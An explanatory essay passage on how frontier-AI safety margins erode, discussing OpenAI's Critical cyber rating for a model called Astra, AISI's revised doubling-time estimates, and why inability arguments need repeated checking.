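We shouldn't infer too much from the exact interval. OpenAI gave its first High rating as a precaution, so that model may have been further below Critical than the rating suggests. The company also defines the levels and judges its own models. And this is one threshold in a field where progress has been unusually fast.

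Astra's rating also doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about its earlier models. An inability argument about one model can remain true after a stronger model appears, as long as nobody gives the older one better tools or a much larger budget. But the claim that "AI can't do this yet" becomes false as soon as any available system can do it. Regulators and companies that plan their defences around such a claim have to keep checking whether it is still true, and they may not know about the system that makes it false.

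Even with good measurements, it is hard to estimate how long a safety margin will last. Suppose that in November 2025 a developer believed its models would become dangerous only if their cyber horizon grew eightfold. AISI then estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, so the margin would have lasted 24 months. Three months later, AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would have cut the margin to 14 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. A developer that had scheduled its next review for a year later could have used up most of the margin before noticing the change.

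OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and 25 days later it confirmed that Astra had reached it. In that time, OpenAI had to switch from relying on its models' limitations to relying on safeguards to contain Astra's abilities. It says a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, but Astra was already well into development when the tests revealed its ability.
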